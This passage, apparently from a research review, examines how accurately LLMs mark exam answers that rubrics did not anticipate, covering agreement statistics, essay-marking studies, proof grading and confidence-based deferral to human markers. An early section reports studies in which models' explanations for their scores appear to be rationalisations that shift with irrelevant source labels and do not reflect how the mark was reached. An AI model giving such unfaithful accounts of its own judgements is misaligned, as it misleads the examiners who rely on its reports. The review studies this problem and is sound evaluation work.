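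Yu and colleagues mark every answer twice, once with a fixed rubric that awards points for particular steps and once with a flexible rubric that allows for uncommon methods, and give the student the higher mark. The pairing answer might get one mark under the fixed rubric and three under the flexible one, so the candidate would get three. Taking the higher mark came closest to the teaching assistants' marks on the quizzes where the researchers tested it. But it only protects candidates against marks that are too low. If a fixed rubric gave the glacier sentence four marks and a flexible one gave it two, the sentence would still get four.

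### Can the model's explanation serve as the record?

An LLM can explain its marks, so it could report when it has extended the rubric. For the pairing answer, it could write that the candidate had derived the formula for n = 100 and deserved both method marks. An examiner who read that would know what had happened, but the explanation is no use if nobody reads it or collects it with similar ones.

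A more basic problem is that the explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the mark. A model produces its explanation the way it produces any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. Williamson cites Naismith and colleagues, who warned that GPT-4's reasons for its ratings could be rationalisations of decisions that depended on irrelevant features. She adds that, without further evidence, an exam board could not tell whether a model had based its mark on only the first half of an answer.

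Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested for this kind of rationalisation. They showed LLMs two summaries of the same document, one by an LLM and one by older software, and asked which was better. When they changed only the labels that said where each summary came from, the models' verdicts and explanations shifted to fit the labels. Wordy or confident phrasing could also sway the models. The effect shrank when the researchers made a model write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then score from those notes without changing them. Exam answers also vary in length and confidence, though marking them is not the same as judging summaries.

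Even a separate mark for each criterion may be misleading. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined the internal activity of 25 small open LLMs as they scored answers from a Taiwanese test of English. They found patterns that corresponded to criteria such as grammar and vocabulary. When they artificially strengthened the "grammar" pattern for answers with deliberately worsened grammar, the score changed, but strengthening the pattern for a different criterion changed it about as much. The advantage of the matching pattern was only about 2% of the effect. So these models could have given separate scores for grammar and vocabulary that came from much the same internal process. None of them had the usual training to follow instructions, and large commercial models may differ.

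One way to check an explanation is to delete the part of the answer it relies on and mark the rest. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) uses this kind of test on models that rate the quality of teaching from transcripts. With the pairing answer, an examiner could remove the lines that show the pairs and leave only 5050. If the model still gave three marks, the pairing can't have earned them. If the mark fell, the pairing lines mattered, though perhaps not for the reason the model gave.

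*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) instead measures how similar LLMs' explanations for their scores are to those of human raters. Close similarity would show that an LLM can write the sort of reason a human rater writes, but not that the reason produced the score.

Human markers' accounts of their own thinking are not fully reliable either, as Williamson acknowledges. A reason can justify a mark even if it doesn't explain what produced the mark. For example, pairing does give the formula's result for n = 100, and an examiner can check this whoever wrote the explanation. But the examiner can't safely use the explanation to predict how the model will mark the next candidate.

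### When an LLM writes its own rubric

Another way to find out what a model would reward is to ask it for a rubric. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral, an open LLM released in 2023, to write scoring rules for 12 middle-school science questions, such as what happens to the particles in water as it warms up. They then compared its rules with those written by experts.

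Mixtral did best when it was given the experts' rules for the other 11 questions and a general description of each grade for the question it was writing rules for. About 78% of its rules then matched one of the experts' rules, and it covered a similar share of the experts' rules. Some of the mismatches were partly differences in wording. For example, one expert rule was that air particles in a ball move faster when the ball warms up, while Mixtral wrote that they move slower in the cold. The physics is the same, but the researchers noted that a pupil who can describe cooling has not necessarily shown that they understand heating.

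The model wrote worse rules when it was given marked examples. Without the general description of each grade, about 69% of its rules matched an expert's, but this fell to 33% when the researchers also gave it up to five answers that people had marked. Many of the new rules only described what an answer should mention, such as "the water molecules before and after heating", and left out the link between temperature and movement. The examples showed which answers had done well but not why, and a few keywords were enough to tell them apart.

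In the University of Georgia's account of the study, Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, calls a related problem "over-inferring". If a pupil mentions a rise in temperature, the model may infer that the pupil also understands that the particles speed up, whereas a teacher would want to see that in the answer. This is another way of extending a rubric, and it would give marks for understanding that the pupil never showed.

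The team also had Mixtral mark 100 answers to each question. With no detailed rules, it graded about a third correctly, which is no better than guessing because there were only two or three possible grades. With the experts' rules it got about half right, and with its own best set about 55%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model simply followed rules more easily when they were in its own style. The difference between the two sets of rules is small compared with the variation between questions, so it is weak evidence that models write better rubrics than people do.

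Mixtral is far behind current models, so its accuracy is a poor guide to theirs. The study also has a limitation that would apply to any model, because writing a rubric and marking an answer are separate tasks. The rules a model writes in a rubric may not determine the marks it gives.

### Reusing a person's marks

In similarity-based marking, a person marks some answers and the software gives matching answers the same mark. It sends the rest to a person, so it never has to judge an answer itself. The software may require an exact match with a list or use a language model to measure how close two answers are in meaning. Williamson reports that the approach has worked very well where marks depend on the presence of particular concepts.

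The first pairing answer would match nothing, so it would go to a marker. Every later answer that matched it would get the same mark, whether the marker gave it three or wrongly gave it one. If the mark was wrong, the system could keep a list of the matches and correct them all together, which is hard to do after a late ruling on handwritten scripts.

If the software matches answers too strictly, people end up marking nearly everything, as they would with essays, where hardly any two answers are alike. If it matches too loosely, it may pair "50 × 101 = 5050" with "50 × 100 = 5050", which differs by one digit and is false. An unexpected answer that only looks like a common one would then never reach a person.

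Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Grading*, combine several kinds of matching in a system that a large e-commerce company has used for staff training and certification exams. An LLM reduces the candidate's answer and the reference answer to a few key points each, and the software compares them. Because a good answer may look nothing like the reference, the system also has the LLM guess what question the candidate was answering, and compares that guess with the real question.

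For the pairing answer, the key points might be "50 pairs", "each makes 101" and "5050", and only the last would match a reference based on the formula. The LLM would probably still infer that the question was about adding the numbers from 1 to 100, which would count in the candidate's favour. But it would infer the same question from an answer that used pairing and got 4950. The comparison shows that an answer is relevant, and other parts of the system have to check whether it is right. A neural network then combines all the comparisons into one score, so an examiner can't easily see how much each contributed.

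### Extracting the listed elements first

Other systems are designed to keep an LLM closer to the rubric by splitting the work into two steps. In *AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, the LLM first finds the elements the rubric requires and enters them in a form with fixed slots. It then gives a mark using the completed form, the rubric and the original answer. The researchers design the slots by hand for each question.

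One of Wang and colleagues' questions asks which plastic stretches most and how to improve the experiment. Full marks require a valid conclusion and two improvements. A student concluded that plastic B stretched the most, and suggested stating the type of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The system entered the conclusion and the suggestion about weight on its form, but not the one about the type of plastic, and gave two marks out of three. The form doesn't show whether the system rejected that suggestion or overlooked it. Wang and colleagues don't report a human mark for this answer, and an examiner might also have rejected the suggestion.

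The two-step method usually matched human markers more closely than the same LLM did when asked for a mark directly, especially on rubrics with several parts. It sometimes did worse on a biology question where marking mostly meant counting listed elements. For 72% of 258 science answers, the number of design improvements recorded on the form matched the number human annotators had agreed on.

For the sum from 1 to 100, the form would presumably have slots for the formula, the substitution and the total. The pairing answer would fill them with "no", "no" and "5050", so the form would look complete even though it didn't record the pairing. AutoSCORE's second step also uses the original answer, so the LLM could still detect the pairing and give credit for it. But its instructions are to settle doubtful cases in favour of the rubric's definitions, which suggests it would give one mark. A system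 that scored from the form alone could not credit the pairing.

The form could instead have a slot for other working that might deserve credit. The form for the pairing answer would then also contain "50 pairs that each make 101", and an examiner could search for every script with an entry in that slot. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and LLMs grade law exams, similarly proposes rubrics that record why an expected step is absent and flag solutions the examiner did not foresee.

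## How accurately do automated scorers mark unexpected answers?

Nobody has a good general figure. Researchers have tested automated scorers on essays, mathematics papers, computing exams and competition proofs, but they usually report how well the scorer agrees with human markers across all answers. Very few have reported results for unexpected answers separately. The limited evidence suggests that scorers make particular mistakes on these answers, marking some too harshly and others too generously.

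### Measuring agreement

Exact agreement is the share of answers that the scorer and a human marker give the same mark. It is easy to understand, but it treats a difference of one mark the same as a difference of ten, and it doesn't correct for agreement by chance. If 90% of candidates earned full marks on a question, software that gave everybody full marks would agree with the human markers 90% of the time.

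Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) deals with both problems:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ ÷ Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ)

Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers that got mark i from the human and mark j from the scorer. Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if the scorer gave out the same set of marks at random. The weight wᵢⱼ is (i − j)² ÷ (N − 1)², where N is the number of possible marks, so a difference of two marks counts four times as much as a difference of one. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

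Suppose 100 candidates answer the question about the sum from 1 to 100, and four of them use pairing. The human markers give those candidates three marks each, and the scorer gives them one each.

| | Scorer gives 0 | Scorer gives 1 | Scorer gives 2 | Scorer gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human gives 0** | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Human gives 1** | 2 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| **Human gives 2** | 0 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 20 |
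| **Human gives 3** | 0 | 4 | 2 | 34 | 40 |
| **Total** | 20 | 24 | 20 | 36 | 100 |

Exact agreement is 84%. For QWK, we can ignore (N − 1)², which appears in both sums and cancels. Twelve answers differ by one mark and contribute 12. The four pairing answers differ by two marks and contribute 4 × 4 = 16, for a total of 28. To find the chance figure, we multiply each row total by each column total, divide by 100, multiply by the squared difference between the marks and add up the results to get 268.8. QWK is therefore 1 − 28 ÷ 268.8, or about 0.90.

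This scorer has given every pairing candidate the wrong mark, yet it would look excellent. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, cite 0.70 as an acceptable level for automated scoring in general education.

Researchers also report the average size of the difference between the scorer's mark and the human's, and the bias, which is the average difference keeping the plus or minus sign. A positive bias means the scorer gives higher marks than humans on average. Correlation shows whether the scorer puts candidates in roughly the same order as the human markers, so a scorer that gave everybody five marks fewer than the humans did would still have a perfect correlation.

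The choice of measure can change the impression a study gives, even when all the markers are human. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level mathematics problems, experts graded the progress of some AI-written solutions from 0 to 3. Pairs of experts gave the same grade 56.2% of the time and came within one point 89.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. An automated scorer's figures therefore mean little until we know how well two people would have agreed on the same work.

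### What an average leaves out

Suppose a scorer marks 1,000 answers, of which 970 are of kinds the rubric's author expected and 30 are not. It marks 95% of the expected answers correctly but only 40% of the unexpected ones. Its overall accuracy is:

(970 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.40) ÷ 1,000 = 93.4%

If an automated scorer marked all 30 unexpected answers in a set of 1,000 wrongly, its overall accuracy would still be 92.2%. A scorer that marked some of them correctly would have a higher figure, but only by about as much as the figure would vary by chance from one set of 1,000 answers to the next. An exam board that saw only the overall figure couldn't tell the two scorers apart.

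Counting the 30 answers separately helps, but 30 is too few for a precise estimate. If the scorer marks 12 of them correctly, its true accuracy on such answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%.

The human marks used for comparison are also least dependable for unexpected answers. Yu and colleagues, who graded calculus quizzes, note that human graders disagree noticeably, especially on borderline or unconventional answers. If a human marker had read the rubric literally and given the pairing answer one mark, a scorer that gave it three would count as wrong.

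A direct test would use answers that the rubric doesn't settle, with marks agreed by several experts, and report the scorer's results on those answers alone. *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment* (Henkel et al., 2024) comes fairly close. Its dataset, AMMORE, contains 53,000 answers from students in several African countries who used an online mathematics tutor. Software with fixed rules had marked 98.7% of the answers correctly. The researchers gave LLMs the remaining answers, which included right answers in formats the rules didn't recognise. The best method, which had the model reason step by step, marked 92% of them correctly.

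That raised overall accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, to 99.9%. But the tutor also used the marks to assess whether each student had mastered a lesson, and the share of students it assessed wrongly fell from 6.9% to 2.6%.

AMMORE is now mainly of historical interest because current LLMs are far more capable. The 92% figure also comes from short answers, many in odd formats, so it is weak evidence of how accurately automated scorers mark new methods or unusual arguments.

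### Essays and the pull towards the middle

Unexpected answers are hard to isolate among essays because no two essays are alike. The largest recent test is OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report by a team of psychologists and AI researchers. Psychology students at three UK universities volunteered 761 essays they had submitted for real assessments between 2022 and 2025. The team had three LLMs mark the essays out of 100 and compared their marks with the official ones. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, their developers' latest at the time.

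The researchers tried 27 prompts on each model. Some prompts included no rubric, some a summary of the grade boundaries and some the full rubric. The prompts also varied in their instructions for reasoning and in the information they gave about the usual spread of marks. The team used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

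| University | Same degree class as the human mark | Average difference in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The Cambridge QWK was close to what the researchers would expect from two human markers, but the other two were lower. The same models did much worse at one university than at another, so a good result in one place doesn't guarantee one elsewhere.

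All the models marked too close to the middle. They typically gave several marks too few to an essay that a human had given 75, and several too many to one that a human had given 50. Some of this would happen with any second marker, because a few essays get top marks only because the first marker was generous, and a second marker will usually put them lower. But two people with similar habits would spread their marks about equally widely, whereas the models' marks were only 47% to 82% as spread out as the human marks. Describing the problem in the prompt did not fix it.

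When the models marked 100 of the essays again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models agreed with one another better than they agreed with people, with a QWK above 0.74 for every pair. They may agree because they make the same mistakes. The models tended to give higher marks to longer essays and those with a wider vocabulary, but these features made almost no difference to the human marks. If an exam board used a second LLM to check the first, their agreement would be weak evidence that an unusual essay had got the right mark.

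Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found an even stronger pull toward the middle with two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant. They chose 50 first-year bioscience essays with a wide range of marks. Their analysis predicted that an essay given 50 by a human marker would get about 16 marks more from the models, while one given 80 would get about 13 fewer. Only one person had marked each essay, so part of that gap may come from inconsistent human marking.

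An essay worth 80 would probably lose marks under such a scorer, whether its argument was conventional or one the rubric's author had never considered. Neither study separates these two cases, so the studies show what happens to excellent work in general and only suggest what happens to unexpected work.

### Strict instructions, liberal instructions and missing rubrics

Exam questions with shorter answers allow a closer look. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, published in July 2026, compares strict and liberal marking instructions using seven questions and 28 scripts from a university exam in discrete mathematics. Its six model set-ups, including ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were somewhat newer than OpRaise's.

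The liberal instructions brought all six models closer to the human marks. ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking's average difference per question fell from 2.29 points to 1.87, the lowest in the study. For the whole exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average difference fell from 12.66 points to 8.00. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* attributes the improvement to partial credit. Under strict instructions, the models withheld marks for sound ideas with imperfect notation or incomplete presentation, where the human graders had given some credit.

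The researchers added the liberal instructions because their early runs had been too harsh, so it isn't surprising that they helped on this exam. But Gemini's correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. If a scorer is too harsh, adding marks almost anywhere will bring its average closer to the human one, even if the wrong candidates get them.

The best set-ups matched the human mark exactly on only 22% of answers, though the study does not report how often a second human grader would have matched it. It also doesn't report results for unexpected answers separately. The 28 scripts and seven questions gave only 196 answers, so if 3% were unexpected, there would be about six.

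In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026), three instructors and four LLMs (GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GLM 5) marked 1,200 short answers from a computing exam. Students had to write commands for tasks such as copying files or changing permissions. Several commands often do the same job, so the rubric listed alternative solutions, along with common mistakes and the deduction for each.

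All four models marked too low on average, and all improved when given the rubric. Gemini's weighted kappa rose from 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.95 between the instructors, and its bias shrank from −0.057 to −0.014 points per question, on questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points. The "no rubric" prompt template still has a place for a correct answer, so the models may have had one sample solution even in those runs. If so, the gain came from extra guidance, including the alternatives, rather than from having something to compare answers with.

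When Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues read individual answers, they found a recurring mistake. A student might create a folder in one question under a different name from the one in the sample solution, then correctly use that name in the next question. The models penalised such answers for not matching the sample because they marked each question separately and could not see where the name came from. The instructors could work out what the student was doing. Giving the models all of a student's answers would help with this problem. The researchers do not report how often it occurred.

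### Proofs that take another route

Mathematical proofs come closest to a proper test of how automated scorers mark unexpected methods. A proof can look nothing like the official solution and still be completely right, and experts can usually tell whether it is.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built ProofBench, a dataset for this kind of marking. It contains 435 proofs that three AI models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof out of seven using a marking scheme, but were told to treat it as a reference, not a rigid checklist, so that valid alternatives would get credit. When two experts marked the same proof, they came within one mark of each other 87.5% of the time.

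The researchers then had LLMs mark the proofs under different instructions. A flexible prompt allowed the scorer to match a valid alternative to the scheme's checkpoints, and a strict one required it to penalise any departure. Marks from OpenAI's o3, the best scorer in the comparison, differed from the experts' by an average of 0.96 with the flexible prompt and 1.10 with the strict one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller o4-mini did better with the strict prompt. Both tended to give too many marks, and the flexible prompt gave them more room to do so. A weaker model may be unable to tell a valid alternative from an invalid one, so telling it to credit alternatives can make its marking less accurate.

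The strict prompt lowered o3's marks by an average of about 0.3 out of seven, but some proofs may have lost much more. If one proof in ten used a different method and only those proofs lost marks, they would have lost about three marks each. We can't tell whether this happened because Ma and colleagues' main results combine proofs that followed the official solution with proofs that didn't.

Google's IMO-Bench is a similar project with problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes the benchmark's automatic proof grader, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro with an official solution and marking guidelines. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that the grader's marks correlate at 0.93 with human marks but can be less accurate on proofs written by AI. The developers of IMO-Bench relied on human experts for their main results.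 A grader could also have a high correlation over all proofs and still mark a few unusual ones inaccurately, as in the pairing table.

In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues tested newer models on 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs, which they made by inserting errors into official solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The two human experts agreed with a QWK of 0.76. With ordinary prompting, none of the models tested on these proofs reached 0.70, even when given the official solution and marking scheme, and without those the best reached 0.53. Because every proof started from the official solution, the study measures whether a scorer detects mistakes in a familiar argument, but not whether it recognises a good argument it hasn't seen.

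The most direct evidence from students comes from a much smaller study. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used the hardest proof question from an assignment in an undergraduate computer science course. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built on o3-mini, which had the rubric and the instructor's solution, each graded 30 students' work. For the quality of the solution, the two human graders chose the same rubric item 87% of the time, while the system agreed with the graduate assistant 67% of the time and with the undergraduate 63%. On the last of the question's five parts, the human graders agreed 93% of the time, while the system agreed with either of them only 33% of the time.

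Mahinpei and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that the system often spotted real mistakes but punished them more severely than people did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. Sometimes it gave a proof a lower grade because the approach was very different from the instructor's. The pairing candidate would lose two marks through this mistake. But the researchers do not say how many students used a different approach or how many of them lost marks, and o3-mini is a small model from early 2025.

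Even a newer model can miss a correct answer that the rubric lists. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026), one question had two correct answers, a vector and its negative, and the rubric explicitly accepted both. GPT-5.1 sometimes failed to recognise the negative as correct, while the other models in the study recognised it consistently. Although this answer was anticipated, a scorer that can miss it may well miss correct answers that the rubric doesn't list.

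### Why some scorers seem too generous and others too harsh

These results can look contradictory because the Linux graders were too harsh, while Kay and colleagues' models were mostly too generous. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared LLM and human marking of university-level proofs and found that some models gave inflated scores, while DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were clearly harsher than the experts.

Part of the explanation is what the scorer has to compare the answer with. Ma and colleagues gave o3 the same proofs with different supporting material:

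| Material given to o3 | Average bias, out of 7 marks |
|---|---|
| Neither official solution nor marking scheme | +0.92 |
| Official solution only | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme only | −0.38 |
| Both | −0.01 |

Without any of this material, o3 gave the weakest proofs about 1.7 marks too many on average. Ma and colleagues suggest that a scorer struggles to judge a proof's progress towards a solution when it has nothing to compare the proof with. An official solution makes missing steps easier to see, but the scorer may start treating that solution's particular choices as requirements. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a system for writing rubrics automatically, reports this problem when an LLM compared answers with one expert's answer and turned any flaws it found into new criteria. These criteria tended to require details from the expert's answer, which risked penalising valid alternatives.

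o3's marks differed from the experts' by nearly one mark on average. Its bias was only −0.01 because the marks that were too high and those that were too low almost cancelled out.

The mathematics exam showed that instructions also matter, and the way people give answers to the model can matter too. When GPT-5.1 marked Kay and colleagues' essays with only the rubric to guide it, it gave 3.6 marks too few on average. When it marked them one after another in the same chat, it gave 7.3 too many. The researchers could not explain the change. The essays and the rubric were the same both times, so calling GPT-5.1 a harsh or generous marker makes little sense without saying how it was used.

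Models also mark differently under identical conditions. On the flawed proofs in Ospanov and colleagues' study, with the same prompt and 16 attempts at each proof, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave about 0.6 marks too few out of seven, while Kimi K2.5 gave about 2.2 too many. But a model's tendency on one set of answers may not carry over to another. In the study of handwritten mathematics, the researchers expected some models to be consistently lenient or strict, but found no such pattern.

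The mix of answers can also make a scorer look biased. A scorer that pulls marks towards the middle will look generous if most of the work is weak and harsh if most of it is strong. Kay and colleagues' models would have seemed very generous in a class of students who deserved 50 and very harsh in a class who deserved 80. Some scorers also give too many marks to well-written answers that are wrong or make no sense.

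How accurately a scorer marks an unexpected answer may depend largely on how closely the answer resembles the expected one. Ospanov and colleagues' proofs kept much of the official solution but hid mistakes inside it, and three of the four models they examined most closely gave these proofs too many marks. In Mahinpei and colleagues' study, some students moved away from the instructor's solution and got too few marks. A scorer that relies heavily on resemblance would make both mistakes, giving the glacier sentence full marks and the pairing answer only one. If the marks wrongly gained and lost in this way were equal across a paper, the scorer's bias would be zero.

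## Can a system recognise an unexpected answer and pass it to a person?

A system can do this only some of the time. Most automated scorers can attach a measure of confidence to each mark, and people can then mark the answers with the lowest confidence. This is called deferral, and it removes errors. But a scorer can assign high confidence to its mark for an answer the rubric doesn't cover, and then no person checks it.

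### How deferral works

For each answer, the software produces a mark and a confidence, usually a number from 0 to 1. The exam board chooses a threshold, say 0.7. The software keeps every mark with a confidence of at least 0.7, and people review the rest. A higher threshold sends them more answers and should leave fewer mistakes among the marks the software keeps.

Coverage is the share of answers that the machine marks. The error rate that matters is the one on that share, because nobody checks those marks:

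coverage = answers the machine marks ÷ all answers

error rate = wrong marks the machine keeps ÷ answers the machine marks

Suppose 1,000 candidates answer the question about the sum from 1 to 100, and the software keeps 800 of the answers and marks 97% of them correctly. Coverage is 80%, the error rate is 3%, and 24 candidates have a wrong mark that no person will see. Suppose also that 30 of the 1,000 used pairing or some other method missing from the rubric. The 24 errors could fall in very different places:

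| | Software defers all 30 unexpected answers | Software defers only 12 of them |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected answers kept and marked wrongly | 0 | 18 |
| Expected answers kept and marked wrongly | 24 | 6 |
| **Wrong marks kept** | **24** | **24** |

Both columns have the same coverage and error rate. In the second, though, a candidate who uses an unexpected method has a 60% chance of getting a wrong mark that nobody checks, while anyone else's chance is below 1%. Studies of deferral usually report only the totals, so an exam board can't use them to work out which column applies to it.

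Someone also has to choose the threshold before the results are known. *Balancing Cost and Quality* (Funayama, Sato and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple procedure. The people running the test decide how much error they will accept. The researchers then try the scorer on answers that people have already marked, and pick the threshold that lets the machine mark as many answers as possible without exceeding that error. They use the same threshold on new answers.

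A threshold for passing answers to a person is reliable only if new answers resemble the ones used to set it. Funayama and colleagues set thresholds for their Japanese questions with 250 marked answers, probably too few to include a rare method.

### Confidence from the model's own probabilities

Funayama and colleagues trained BERT, an early Google language model, on marked answers. For each new answer, the model calculates a probability for every possible mark and awards the most likely one. If it gave the pairing answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.90, 0.03 and 0.05 for marks of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the mark would be 1 and the confidence 0.90.

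The model assigns a probability to each of the four available marks, and these must add up to 1. It has no option for "the rubric doesn't cover this", so it divides all the probability among those marks, however strange the answer is.

The researchers also tried a "trust score", which compares the new answer with the nearest training answers:

trust score = d₂ ÷ (d₁ + d₂)

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest training answer with the predicted mark, and d₂ is the distance to the nearest one with any other mark. An answer with distances of 1 and 3 gets 0.75, and so does one with distances of 10 and 30, even though the second is far from every training answer. The raw distances would show that it is unusual, but the score depends only on their ratio.

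A third method, a Gaussian process, estimates how much the predicted mark might vary. On ten English-language questions and 17 Japanese ones, all three methods mostly kept the overall error close to the chosen limit, and none was clearly best. With the strictest limit, the machine could mark about twice as many answers itself on questions where human graders agreed well as on questions where they didn't. Funayama and colleagues assumed that people mark deferred answers perfectly, but acknowledged that the graders in their data sometimes disagreed.

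Schneider, Richner and Riser (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers*, describe software that measures how close an answer is to the correct one. It marks close answers as correct and distant ones as incorrect, and leaves those in between to the teacher. Having two thresholds lets teachers treat failing a good answer as worse than passing a bad one. On a dataset of about 10 million answers from an online assessment platform, the model was right about 86.5% of the time when it marked everything. If a teacher wanted no good answers failed and an error rate of 2% for passing bad ones, it could still mark about 10% of the questions.

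That is a small saving, but the strict limit helps good answers that nobody expected reach a teacher. Such an answer may look nothing like the teacher's answer, and under a looser limit the system would confidently fail it instead of classing it as uncertain.

### Confidence from repeated marking

These models are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers who use LLMs often have the model mark each answer several times. If the marks keep changing, a person should probably check the answer.

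In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) call their version SURE. They used work by 46 students on 130 questions from a programming course for psychology students. Three small OpenAI models each marked every answer 20 times. The most common mark became the predicted mark, and the share of runs that gave it became the confidence. If 13 of the 20 runs gave the pairing answer three marks and the other seven gave it one, the confidence would be 0.65.

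The researchers tried different thresholds on the first assignment, which had 47 questions, then fixed the threshold at 0.7 for the other four. They simulated human review by replacing each deferred mark with one from a randomly chosen human grader.

Running a single model repeatedly was not a good way to find its mistakes. All or nearly all of the 20 runs often agreed on a wrong mark, so the software kept it. Pooling the three models' marks worked much better. After review, the pooled system was right about 93% of the time, compared with 91% to 95% for the individual human graders. Review also made a large difference to some students' grades. Without it, one student's grade on an assignment, on a ten-point scale, was 3.2 points below the range the human graders' marks supported. The largest gap after review was 0.4 points.

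The pooled system would have saved the graders between 26% and 58% of their time on those four assignments. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 40% to 90%, but the 90% comes from the first assignment, on which the researchers had tuned the thresholds. Single models saved up to 87% on the later assignments, partly because they failed to defer answers they had marked incorrectly. None of these figures includes the time spent running the models.

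Korthals and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5, using seven runs for each answer. Its marks were so consistent that human review would have taken only about 7% of the usual marking time. But review also helped less, raising the share of course grades within the human range from 78% to 87%. Pooling GPT-5 with two weaker models raised that share to 96% and saved about 40% of the marking time. The weaker models' disagreement seems to have flagged some of GPT-5's confident mistakes for a person to check. A board might lose this benefit if it replaced the weaker models with stronger ones that tend to agree, as the models in OpRaise's essay study did.

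A smaller gain appears in Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, a January study of short answers to science questions. An older open model, Qwen 2.5, marked each answer ten times using the question, a reference answer and the grading guidelines. The researchers then raised the required level of agreement from 55% to 95%:

| Marking scheme | Coverage | Accuracy on the answers kept |
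|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 98.2% → 85.6% | 77.4% → 81.1% |
| Five categories | 92.8% → 54% | 59.3% → 64.1% |

For every 1,000 answers under the simpler scheme, the stricter rule sends another 126 to people. Judging by the figures, the model had marked about 60 of those wrongly and 66 correctly, so roughly half of the extra work is useful. But about 162 of the answers not sent to people still have wrong marks, and nearly every run gave those same marks. With five categories, the rule catches about half of the errors but sends another 388 answers to people.

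Qwen 2.5 is well behind current models, so we can infer little about their accuracy from its results. The study is more useful for showing how slowly accuracy can rise as people take on more of the work. Deng and colleagues also changed the wording of answers in several ways, and swapping in synonyms harmed the marking most. Some of the swaps changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so this isn't a clean test of how correct answers in unexpected words are marked.

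### Confidence from the candidate's other marks

Item response theory looks for marks that are surprising for a particular candidate. It is a standard tool for analysing tests, and it estimates how able each candidate is and how hard each item is. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a candidate earns the credit is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The expected mark, p, is calculated from the candidate's ability (θ), the item's difficulty (b) and how sharply the item separates stronger candidates from weaker ones (a). If the machine's mark, on a scale from 0 to 1, is far from p, a person marks the item. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this distance the "risk" of accepting the machine's judgement.

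Suppose the machine refuses the method mark for the sum from 1 to 100 (a = 1, b = 0) to two candidates who both used pairing, and a person reviews a refusal only if its risk is above 0.3. A strong candidate with an ability of 2 had an 88% chance of earning the mark, so the risk is 0.88 and a person reviews the refusal. A weaker candidate with an ability of −1 had a 27% chance, so the risk is 0.27 and the refusal stands. The machine made the same mistake on identical answers, but only the candidate who was already doing well gets a second reading.

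Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2024), in *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics*, tested the method on a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. The 252 participating students handed in 3,041 handwritten pages. GPT-4o transcribed them, and GPT-4-Turbo marked every rubric item ten times.

The researchers measured agreement with R², the square of the correlation between the machine's totals and the human ones. R² was 0.72 when the machine marked 80% of the items it considered, 0.91 when it marked 50%, and 0.96 when it marked 21%.

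Much of that improvement came from a separate rule that the machine could award credit but not refuse it. A person marked every item the machine classed as incorrect, even when its confidence was high. This rule helps the pairing candidate, because somebody has to read her working before she loses method marks. It doesn't help with the glacier sentence from the GCSE study, which gets marks it shouldn't, and it requires a lot of human marking in an exam where many candidates get things wrong.

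The 80%, 50% and 21% figures also exclude any part of a problem on which the machine gave no credit, because the researchers assumed the student had skipped it. Kortemeyer (2026) points out in *What a difference two years make* that teaching assistants had given some credit on 43% of those parts. These could include the answers a person ought to see, where the student did something worthwhile but the machine gave no credit.

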